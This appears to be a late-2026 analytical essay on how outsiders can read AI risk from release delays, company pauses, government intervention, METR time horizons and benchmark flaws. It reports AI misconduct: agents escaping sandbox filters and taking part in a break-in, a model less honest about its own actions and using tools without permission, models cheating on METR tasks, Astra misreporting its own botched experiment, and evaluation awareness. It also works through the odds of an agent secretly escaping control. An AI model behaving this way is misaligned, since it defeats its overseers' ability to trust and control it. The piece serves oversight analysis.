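Delays have ordinary causes too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff in September 2026 about a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. It also reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its new GPT-6 Astra model was straining its computing capacity. A company that is short of chips has a reason to slow down whether or not its models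 are dangerous, and it looks better if it attributes the delay to safety.

### Missing documents and added safeguards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A rushed launch, a bad test result or a narrow reading of the company's own promises could explain a missing document. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so failing to publish one may now break the law. A missing report is still better evidence about a company's procedures than about how dangerous the model is.

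Added safeguards reveal more about the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards stopped everyday programmers from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive areas of biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A company has little reason to turn away paying customers unless its tests found a dangerous ability, or at least failed to rule one out. But users see only the refusals, so they can't tell which happened.

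### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and described the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. The model card ran to 244 pages and, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out, was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

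Anthropic attributed the delay to a lack of safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to develop them on a less risky model first and hoped eventually to offer models of this class widely. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the statement, found the security risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

Others suspected marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not evaluate the model or tell what role humans had played in its discoveries. In February 2019, OpenAI had similarly withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model over fears of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of it. The $100 million in credits doesn't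 rule out marketing either, since credits cost Anthropic only the computing power behind them.

Outsiders had one independent check in April. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was more capable than earlier ones, mainly in simulated attacks with many steps. However, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended systems. Some critics thought Rob Wiblin's coverage was alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that they were right at 50/50, which was reasonable given the evidence then available.

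### Which parts of the warning held up

The announcement had combined finding flaws in software with exploit development, which is writing code that uses a known flaw to break in. By June there was enough evidence to separate the two abilities.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. Because the ranges overlap, the gap between the two models is uncertain.

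Part of the public argument came from confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a much stronger one. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to show differences between the best models.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

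The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly run other AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still thinks that fewer false alarms are one of the model's advantages, and curl's maintainers agreed that there weren't many. This is consistent with the curl result, because when software has few flaws left, most of the alarms from even a good detector will be false.

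Anthropic's warning therefore held up well for exploit development but remains unproven for finding flaws. Nobody can directly test its third part, that general release would have been dangerous, because an effective restriction prevents the attacks that would show it was needed. Epoch AI expects wide access to such abilities would force companies to patch software much faster.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction. This was consistent with its April statement that wider release depended on better safeguards. But outsiders could not tell whether better safeguards or competition had determined the date.

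The restriction was also a late sign of a longer trend. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that models showed sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 brought a notable jump in February 2026. Zvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the trend, given its size and the time that had passed. Following public models would have given outsiders months more warning than waiting for a company to declare one too dangerous to sell.

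### The government's intervention in June

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare gives this account in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

Several explanations for the forced withdrawal fitted what outsiders knew in June, so it was weaker evidence of danger than it seemed, even though it overrode the company's commercial interests. Officials might have found a serious weakness in the safeguards, or wanted more time for tests. Export controls govern who can obtain a technology abroad, so the concern might have been foreign access rather than the models' behaviour. A political dispute with Anthropic could also have produced the order.

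The last explanation became less likely two weeks later. On 26 June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with approval for each customer. This similar treatment of a rival suggests a general worry about powerful models, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

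The return of Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic might have fixed a problem or officials might have decided there wasn't one. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The public knew officials had been worried enough to act, but couldn't tell whether they had been right without seeing the test results.

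### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's decisions to stop work became public at very different speeds.

| Decision | When it took effect | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in internal access to a long-running model | Weeks before 20 July | 20 July, after OpenAI had restored limited access |
| Two-week pause in some training | After the Hugging Face attack | 18 August, after the pause |
| Pause in training and testing of the most capable models | 20 September | 25 September |
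| End of the September pause | 1 October | 23 October |

The first case involved a model trained to work on problems for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests and added monitoring before restoring access. It published this account one day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so for a day readers knew about a problem that seemed under control but not about the larger one.

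OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The announcement gave two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

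That rating matters because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against a Critical model's risks during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, yet the model was on the market by 11 September. People learned of the possible rating at most three and a half weeks before they could use the model.

The measures were too expensive to be only a gesture. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, though outsiders could not verify either statement. Altman also told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour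 that might require such a pause. A month later, it described its models' conduct in the break-ins as misaligned, so its decision not to pause had been poor evidence that its models were safe.

The September pause followed another escape, in which an agent doing an information search found a gap in the filters around its test environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI said its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI's security alert had come eight days after the compromise of Hugging Face began. The faster response is encouraging, but one case can't show how many escapes the monitoring misses.

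KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to different incidents, so someone who read only headlines could have misunderstood what prompted it.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had resumed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dated the end of the pause to 1 October. If both are right, training had been running for about three weeks before the public found out.

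The end of a pause would be more informative if companies said beforehand what had to change. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a literature search that found no solid framework for deciding when to resume. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Publishing that documentation would let outsiders check whether companies had met their own conditions.

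### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

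A company gets bad publicity when it admits that its product deceives users, so these details are more credible than a general claim that a model is too powerful to release. The cancellation also showed that a more capable model can be less safe than the one before it.

Other motives could have affected the timing. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while technology companies faced new pressure over safety. OpenAI also said it would focus on future models it expected to be even more capable, which investors would have been glad to hear. These motives might explain why OpenAI publicised the decision, but they don't give it a reason to invent the faults. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI gave up weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of products.

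### Results from models the public can't use

Companies sometimes reveal what an unreleased model can do by publishing its work. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the proof-checking program Lean had verified the main result. Days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. One described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some of these codes, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

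Computer-checked proofs are unusually good evidence because a company can't exaggerate them. Anyone can run the checker without access to the model. The proofs set a minimum for what the best private system can do, but they don't show how many attempts failed, how much computing power the work took or how much people helped.

A result from an internal model does not prove that public models are less capable. To measure the gap, outsiders would have to give a public model the same problem, time and budget. They would also have to act quickly, because once the answer is online, a model might find it in a search or learn it in training. A better test would use similar problems whose answers nobody has published.

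OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. Someone who watched only product launches would have had no warning, because the model could access the internet without being released to customers.

A model's release date is a fairly good guide to when the risk of misuse begins, because most criminals can't misuse a model until its developer releases it or someone steals it. But loss of control and AI research automation can begin as soon as the developer's staff start using a model. That may be weeks or months before its release, and the developer may shelve the model without ever releasing it.

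Companies also have reasons to release models quietly or not at all. A modest version number and a short announcement attract less attention from regulators and journalists. After the government's intervention in June, a developer might expect a launch to bring delays and scrutiny that internal use avoids. SB 53 also requires a public report for a release but not for internal use. Stricter release rules could therefore reduce public evidence if companies responded by keeping their best models internal for longer.

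### What silence can reveal

In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on nuclear fission. He found no response. The leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and Flyorov concluded that their governments had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April. David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

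Flyorov reached the right conclusion more than three years before the first nuclear test. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940. His inference worked because fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and scientists normally rush to publish exciting discoveries. But the silence couldn't show how close anyone was to a bomb, and Soviet spies in Britain had already supplied more direct evidence.

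An AI company's silence is weak evidence that it has made a dangerous discovery, because companies keep many results secret for commercial reasons. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company has made such a discovery, and a 90% chance that it would stop publishing if it had. If companies without such a discovery stopped publishing only 5% of the time, silence would raise the probability to about 49%. If they stopped 60% of the time, silence would raise it to only about 7%. These numbers are invented, but they show why observers need to know how often a company normally publishes before they can interpret a gap.

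The restrictions on cryptography in December 2026 were different because the public heard about them. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team. On 5 December, the companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced no pause, but said that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the government about weaknesses that they believed posed no immediate threat to the public.

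Flyorov had to infer that a secret existed, whereas in December outsiders knew there were unpublished findings but not which systems they affected or how serious they were. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reported that the discoveries concerned cryptography already in use and had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems. That advice was the best clue to how serious the findings were. Replacing encryption is expensive, so urging it suggests that officials took the findings seriously.

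The announcement also makes later silence less informative. If OpenAI and Anthropic publish little on cryptography in 2027, they may have found something worse, or they may only be following the restrictions they announced. A company could also avoid suspicion by continuing to publish harmless papers while withholding the important ones, and a search like Flyorov's for missing papers would not detect this.

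## Public capability tests and their trends

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it directly instead of guessing its abilities from the company's behaviour. The best-known results come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which reports a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) meant in the real world. Most people can picture a day's work more easily than they can interpret a score of 70%.

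### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its contractors as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The recorded length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR records two hours. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

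*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is always 50%.

Suppose *h* is four hours and *β* is 1. The model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, because 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. It should complete 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR would report a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

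Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists real values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence ranges for the 50% horizon.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

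Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon, the headline measure, grew 2.4-fold, but the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold. A user who needed reliable work would have noticed much less progress than a 2.4-fold increase.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human contractors, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The contractors start without knowing the project, so someone familiar with it might need much less than 12 hours.

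### What METR found in November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed new tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR had warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

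In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about one hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27). Over 20 months, that averages one doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months.

This comparison is rough because METR measured the two figures on different tasks. If the recorded human times for the new tasks were too long by a factor of 2.3, the true horizon would be about 12 hours and the average doubling time 5.6 months. If they were too short by the same factor, the horizon would be about 62 hours and the doubling time 3.4 months.

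ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. But an error that affects only the long tasks would change the trend. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

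Equal multiples of task length can also be unequal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it matters less for growth since March 2025, when the horizon had already passed 30 minutes.

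METR also tested models on work that software can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the newest models had improved at evaluation design within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

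### Turning the trend into a warning

A trend becomes a warning only when someone decides in advance what level would be dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the US research organisation RAND, suggests that governments should rethink their longer timelines once AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, so an observer could use a 50% horizon of 80 hours as the threshold.

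If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *d* months, it will reach a threshold *H* in *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*) months. Going from 27 hours to 80 hours takes about 1.57 doublings. A reasonable date range should also allow for error in the starting point and for a return to METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months.

| True horizon in November 2026 | 80 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months | 80 hours if it doubles every 7 months |
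|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 27 hours | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| 62 hours | End of December 2026 | February 2027 |

The range runs from the end of December 2026 to June 2028. The forecast would have failed if no public model had reached 80 hours on the same kind of tasks by July 2028. It could also be checked earlier, in November 2027, when a horizon that started at 27 hours would be about 270 hours at the faster pace and about 90 hours at the slower one.

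A slower pace is plausible. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of companies' spending on compute. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

The 80-hour threshold could also prove to be a poor sign of what AI can do in practice if models passed it but companies still couldn't give them two-week projects.

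The observer must also decide beforehand how to count cheating, such as passing the automatic check without doing the task, because the choice can determine whether a model crosses the 80-hour threshold. According to Metavert, METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 if they were excluded, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

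An earlier forecast shows why a range is useful. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Yet METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median. The new tasks make the comparison imperfect, but one noisy result in February was a poor reason to abandon the forecast.

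The warning may have to come long before models reach the danger threshold. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, then two years before reaching 80 hours it would be only 47 minutes. A legislature that needed two years to pass a law by that point would have had to start when models were slightly less capable than those of March 2025.

### What a 50% success rate means for risk

A criminal who can tell when an attack has worked can try again after a failure, but in practice this helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. Five such attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would probably complete only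 about two-thirds of them, however often it tried.

An agent trying to escape human control might get only one attempt, because a mistake could alert its operators. If escaping took 20 steps and the agent had a 95% chance of completing each one unnoticed, it would complete all 20 only 36% of the time. A 50% success rate could therefore worry a security team even if it is too low for a reliable secret escape.

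The measure also covers a narrow range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 27-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that a model can do 27 hours of laboratory work on a pathogen. Time horizons also measure only ability, so they can't show whether a model would try to deceive its operators. Developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so the public figure is only a minimum for what AI can do.

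Time horizons are most relevant to AI research automation, since much of that work is programming. Even there, the weaker results on designing evaluations show that a model may be able to code an experiment but not choose a useful one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR has not published horizons for every major model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more models by combining many benchmarks into one score. For example, a weak and a medium model might both take an easy test, while the medium model and a strong one take a hard test. The medium model's results link the two tests, so Epoch can place all three models on one scale. Epoch AI (2025) reported that this method can compare frontier models with models trained on 100,000 times less compute, even though any single test would be far too easy for the former or far too hard for the latter.

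In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone worried about automated programming would learn more from the software score than from the overall one.

Unlike an hour of work, an index point has no everyday meaning. The index can show that one model is more capable than another, but not how much more dangerous a two-point rise makes AI. The index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can easily train models in these subjects because software can check the answers. A general index made mostly of such tests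 could rise faster even if abilities such as judgement or persuasion improved at their old pace.

### A hacking test with no room left

Some tests measure dangerous abilities directly. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and described this as the most the test could measure.

Low scores on ExploitBench could offer some reassurance. Astra's perfect score removes that reassurance, and the test can no longer distinguish Astra from a much better hacker. The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, on which Claude Mythos Preview stood out in April, should stay useful for longer because a model must complete many steps in a row.

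Independent researchers may also struggle to repeat a developer's hacking tests. The public version of a model may refuse to write attack code, so a low score could reflect its safeguards rather than a lack of ability. To measure the ability, testers need a version without those safeguards, which they usually have to request from the company.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard public test of AI programming. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check it. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create it, said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026), this was because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

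The first fault, called contamination, raises scores. The problems came from public websites, so a model could have been trained on the human fixes before being tested. An observer might then report an advance in programming when the model had only memorized more of the answers. Unfair rejections lower scores. If the tests wrongly rejected correct solutions to 10% of the problems, even a perfect programmer would score only 90%, and progress would seem to stop at about that level even if models kept improving. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, because a model could get it only by reproducing the particular solutions that the tests accepted.

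Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. Researchers have also found evidence of contamination in many widely used tests. In 2025, Epoch AI examined OSWorld, a test of how well AI can operate a computer. It found that most tasks took people only a few minutes and that success often depended on how a model interpreted ambiguous instructions. The test also changed over time, so scores from different dates might not be comparable.

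### Scores and real work

Epoch AI tried to measure usefulness more directly by giving models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the results by the standard it would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

A score of 65% doesn't mean a model can save 65% of an employee's time, because the parts it misses may be the hardest. For example, when Astra ran a trial experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Trusting that report would have left an employer worse off than having no report.

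Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the trial in November with six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly tied on the ECI. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

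No model passed any task in the October trial, but Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task once models can do it, the remaining set will always make AI look unable to do the job. A count of the tasks removed would show progress that the average score doesn't. The trial also covers only one small organisation, whose tasks may be unusually hard or easy for AI.

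OpenAI's own data suggest a similar gap. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of the staff-assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much larger. He used ECI scores to estimate that the best models of September should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI.

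The factor of 133 probably overstates how misleading METR's tests are. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon in METR's data file in early October was 3.1 hours, for a model from April, which is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some tasks that staff give to agents may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could not do better than 80%. Still, Epoch's trial and OpenAI's data both indicate that a time horizon overstates how much ordinary work a model can do without help.

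The horizon can still be useful as a warning. Break-ins often have a clear test of success, which is whether the attacker gets into the system. Benchmarks with checkable answers may therefore be a better guide to hacking than to office work.

### Flattering comparisons

Developers choose which scores to publish and how to run the tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to do. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, pointed out that Astra's setup let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's chart compared this score with those of older models run under less favourable conditions. The setup may be fair, since the finished product may work the same way, but the chart mixes improvements in the model with improvements in the setup.

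In other cases, the tested model was not the one the public received. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release.

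Testing many variants can produce a high score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good models take a test with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will average about 20 points above their true level. If a company publishes only that score, readers will overestimate the model, even though the score is real.

Test scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The released version scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, so both results could be correct. Only Epoch's result described what customers could use at the time, but OpenAI's was a better indication of what would soon be possible.

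### Private tasks and independent runs

Keeping tasks secret is the main defence against contamination. METR has private tasks, and when it tests a freely downloadable model through an outside provider, it requires the provider to keep no data. Sarma and colleagues also recommend tests that add new questions every month or generate them as the test runs. Fresh questions make memorised answers less useful, but scores are comparable over time only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

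Independent runs let outsiders test the released model under the same conditions as its rivals. METR checks for cheating by combining automated searches with human review, and several people examine each suspicious run. These checks matter most for long tasks. According to Metavert, METR's review found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Neither private tasks nor careful review can fully solve evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it may be in a test and behaves differently.

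Keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from checking them for errors like those in SWE-bench Verified. Independent testers are also slow and have limited staff. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation and doesn't test every major model. It publishes a time horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, and it didn't have one for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. Anyone who followed only the list of time horizons would have missed the cheating, which may have been a more important warning than another rise in the trend.

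## Public signals compared with internal evaluations

A developer may test and use a model for months before most outsiders can try it. The developer also has complete logs of what its agents did, measurements from training, and records of how it used its compute and staff time. For example, only Anthropic could search its 481 million transcripts for break-ins.

Internal evidence also has faults. A model may notice that it is being tested, the tests may be too weak to detect a new ability, and the company decides which results to publish.

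### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how detailed a company's information about its own research can be. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

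The increase could come from better agents, from staff choosing more suitable tasks, or from both. Suppose the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for coding tasks. If staff hand over equal numbers of each, the average is 52%. If they switch to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average rises to 68%, although the agents are no better at either. OpenAI can check its logs for such a shift, but a reader who has only the average can't detect it.

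OpenAI also reported in September that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. This figure is easy to misread because, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, it measures how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to the total.

Google DeepMind keeps an internal index of its models' capabilities. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the index had risen steadily and that the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. According to the forecasting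 firm FutureSearch, Argon's model card lists the company's two thresholds for AI research automation as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one before the end of 2027 at about 31%.

In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. This and the October account could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If progress would otherwise have slowed, growing help from AI could have kept the index rising at its old rate. To check this, outsiders would need the index scores and a record of what AI contributed to each model.

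### Fourteen measures of research automation

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues rated each of their 14 proposed measures for how feasible it would be to collect and how sensitive it would seem to companies. They also suggested who could start collecting or reporting the measures. The table groups them by the most promising source.

| Source | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
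| Outsiders' estimates | Number of AI researchers and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Outsiders' estimates, with details in confidential reports | How a company divides its compute among activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Confidential reports | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Confidential reports | AI attempts to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
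| Confidential reports | Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Company data | Scores on tests of AI research skills | High | Low |
| Company data | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Company data | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Company data | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
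| Company data | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Company data | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Company data | How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Company data | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
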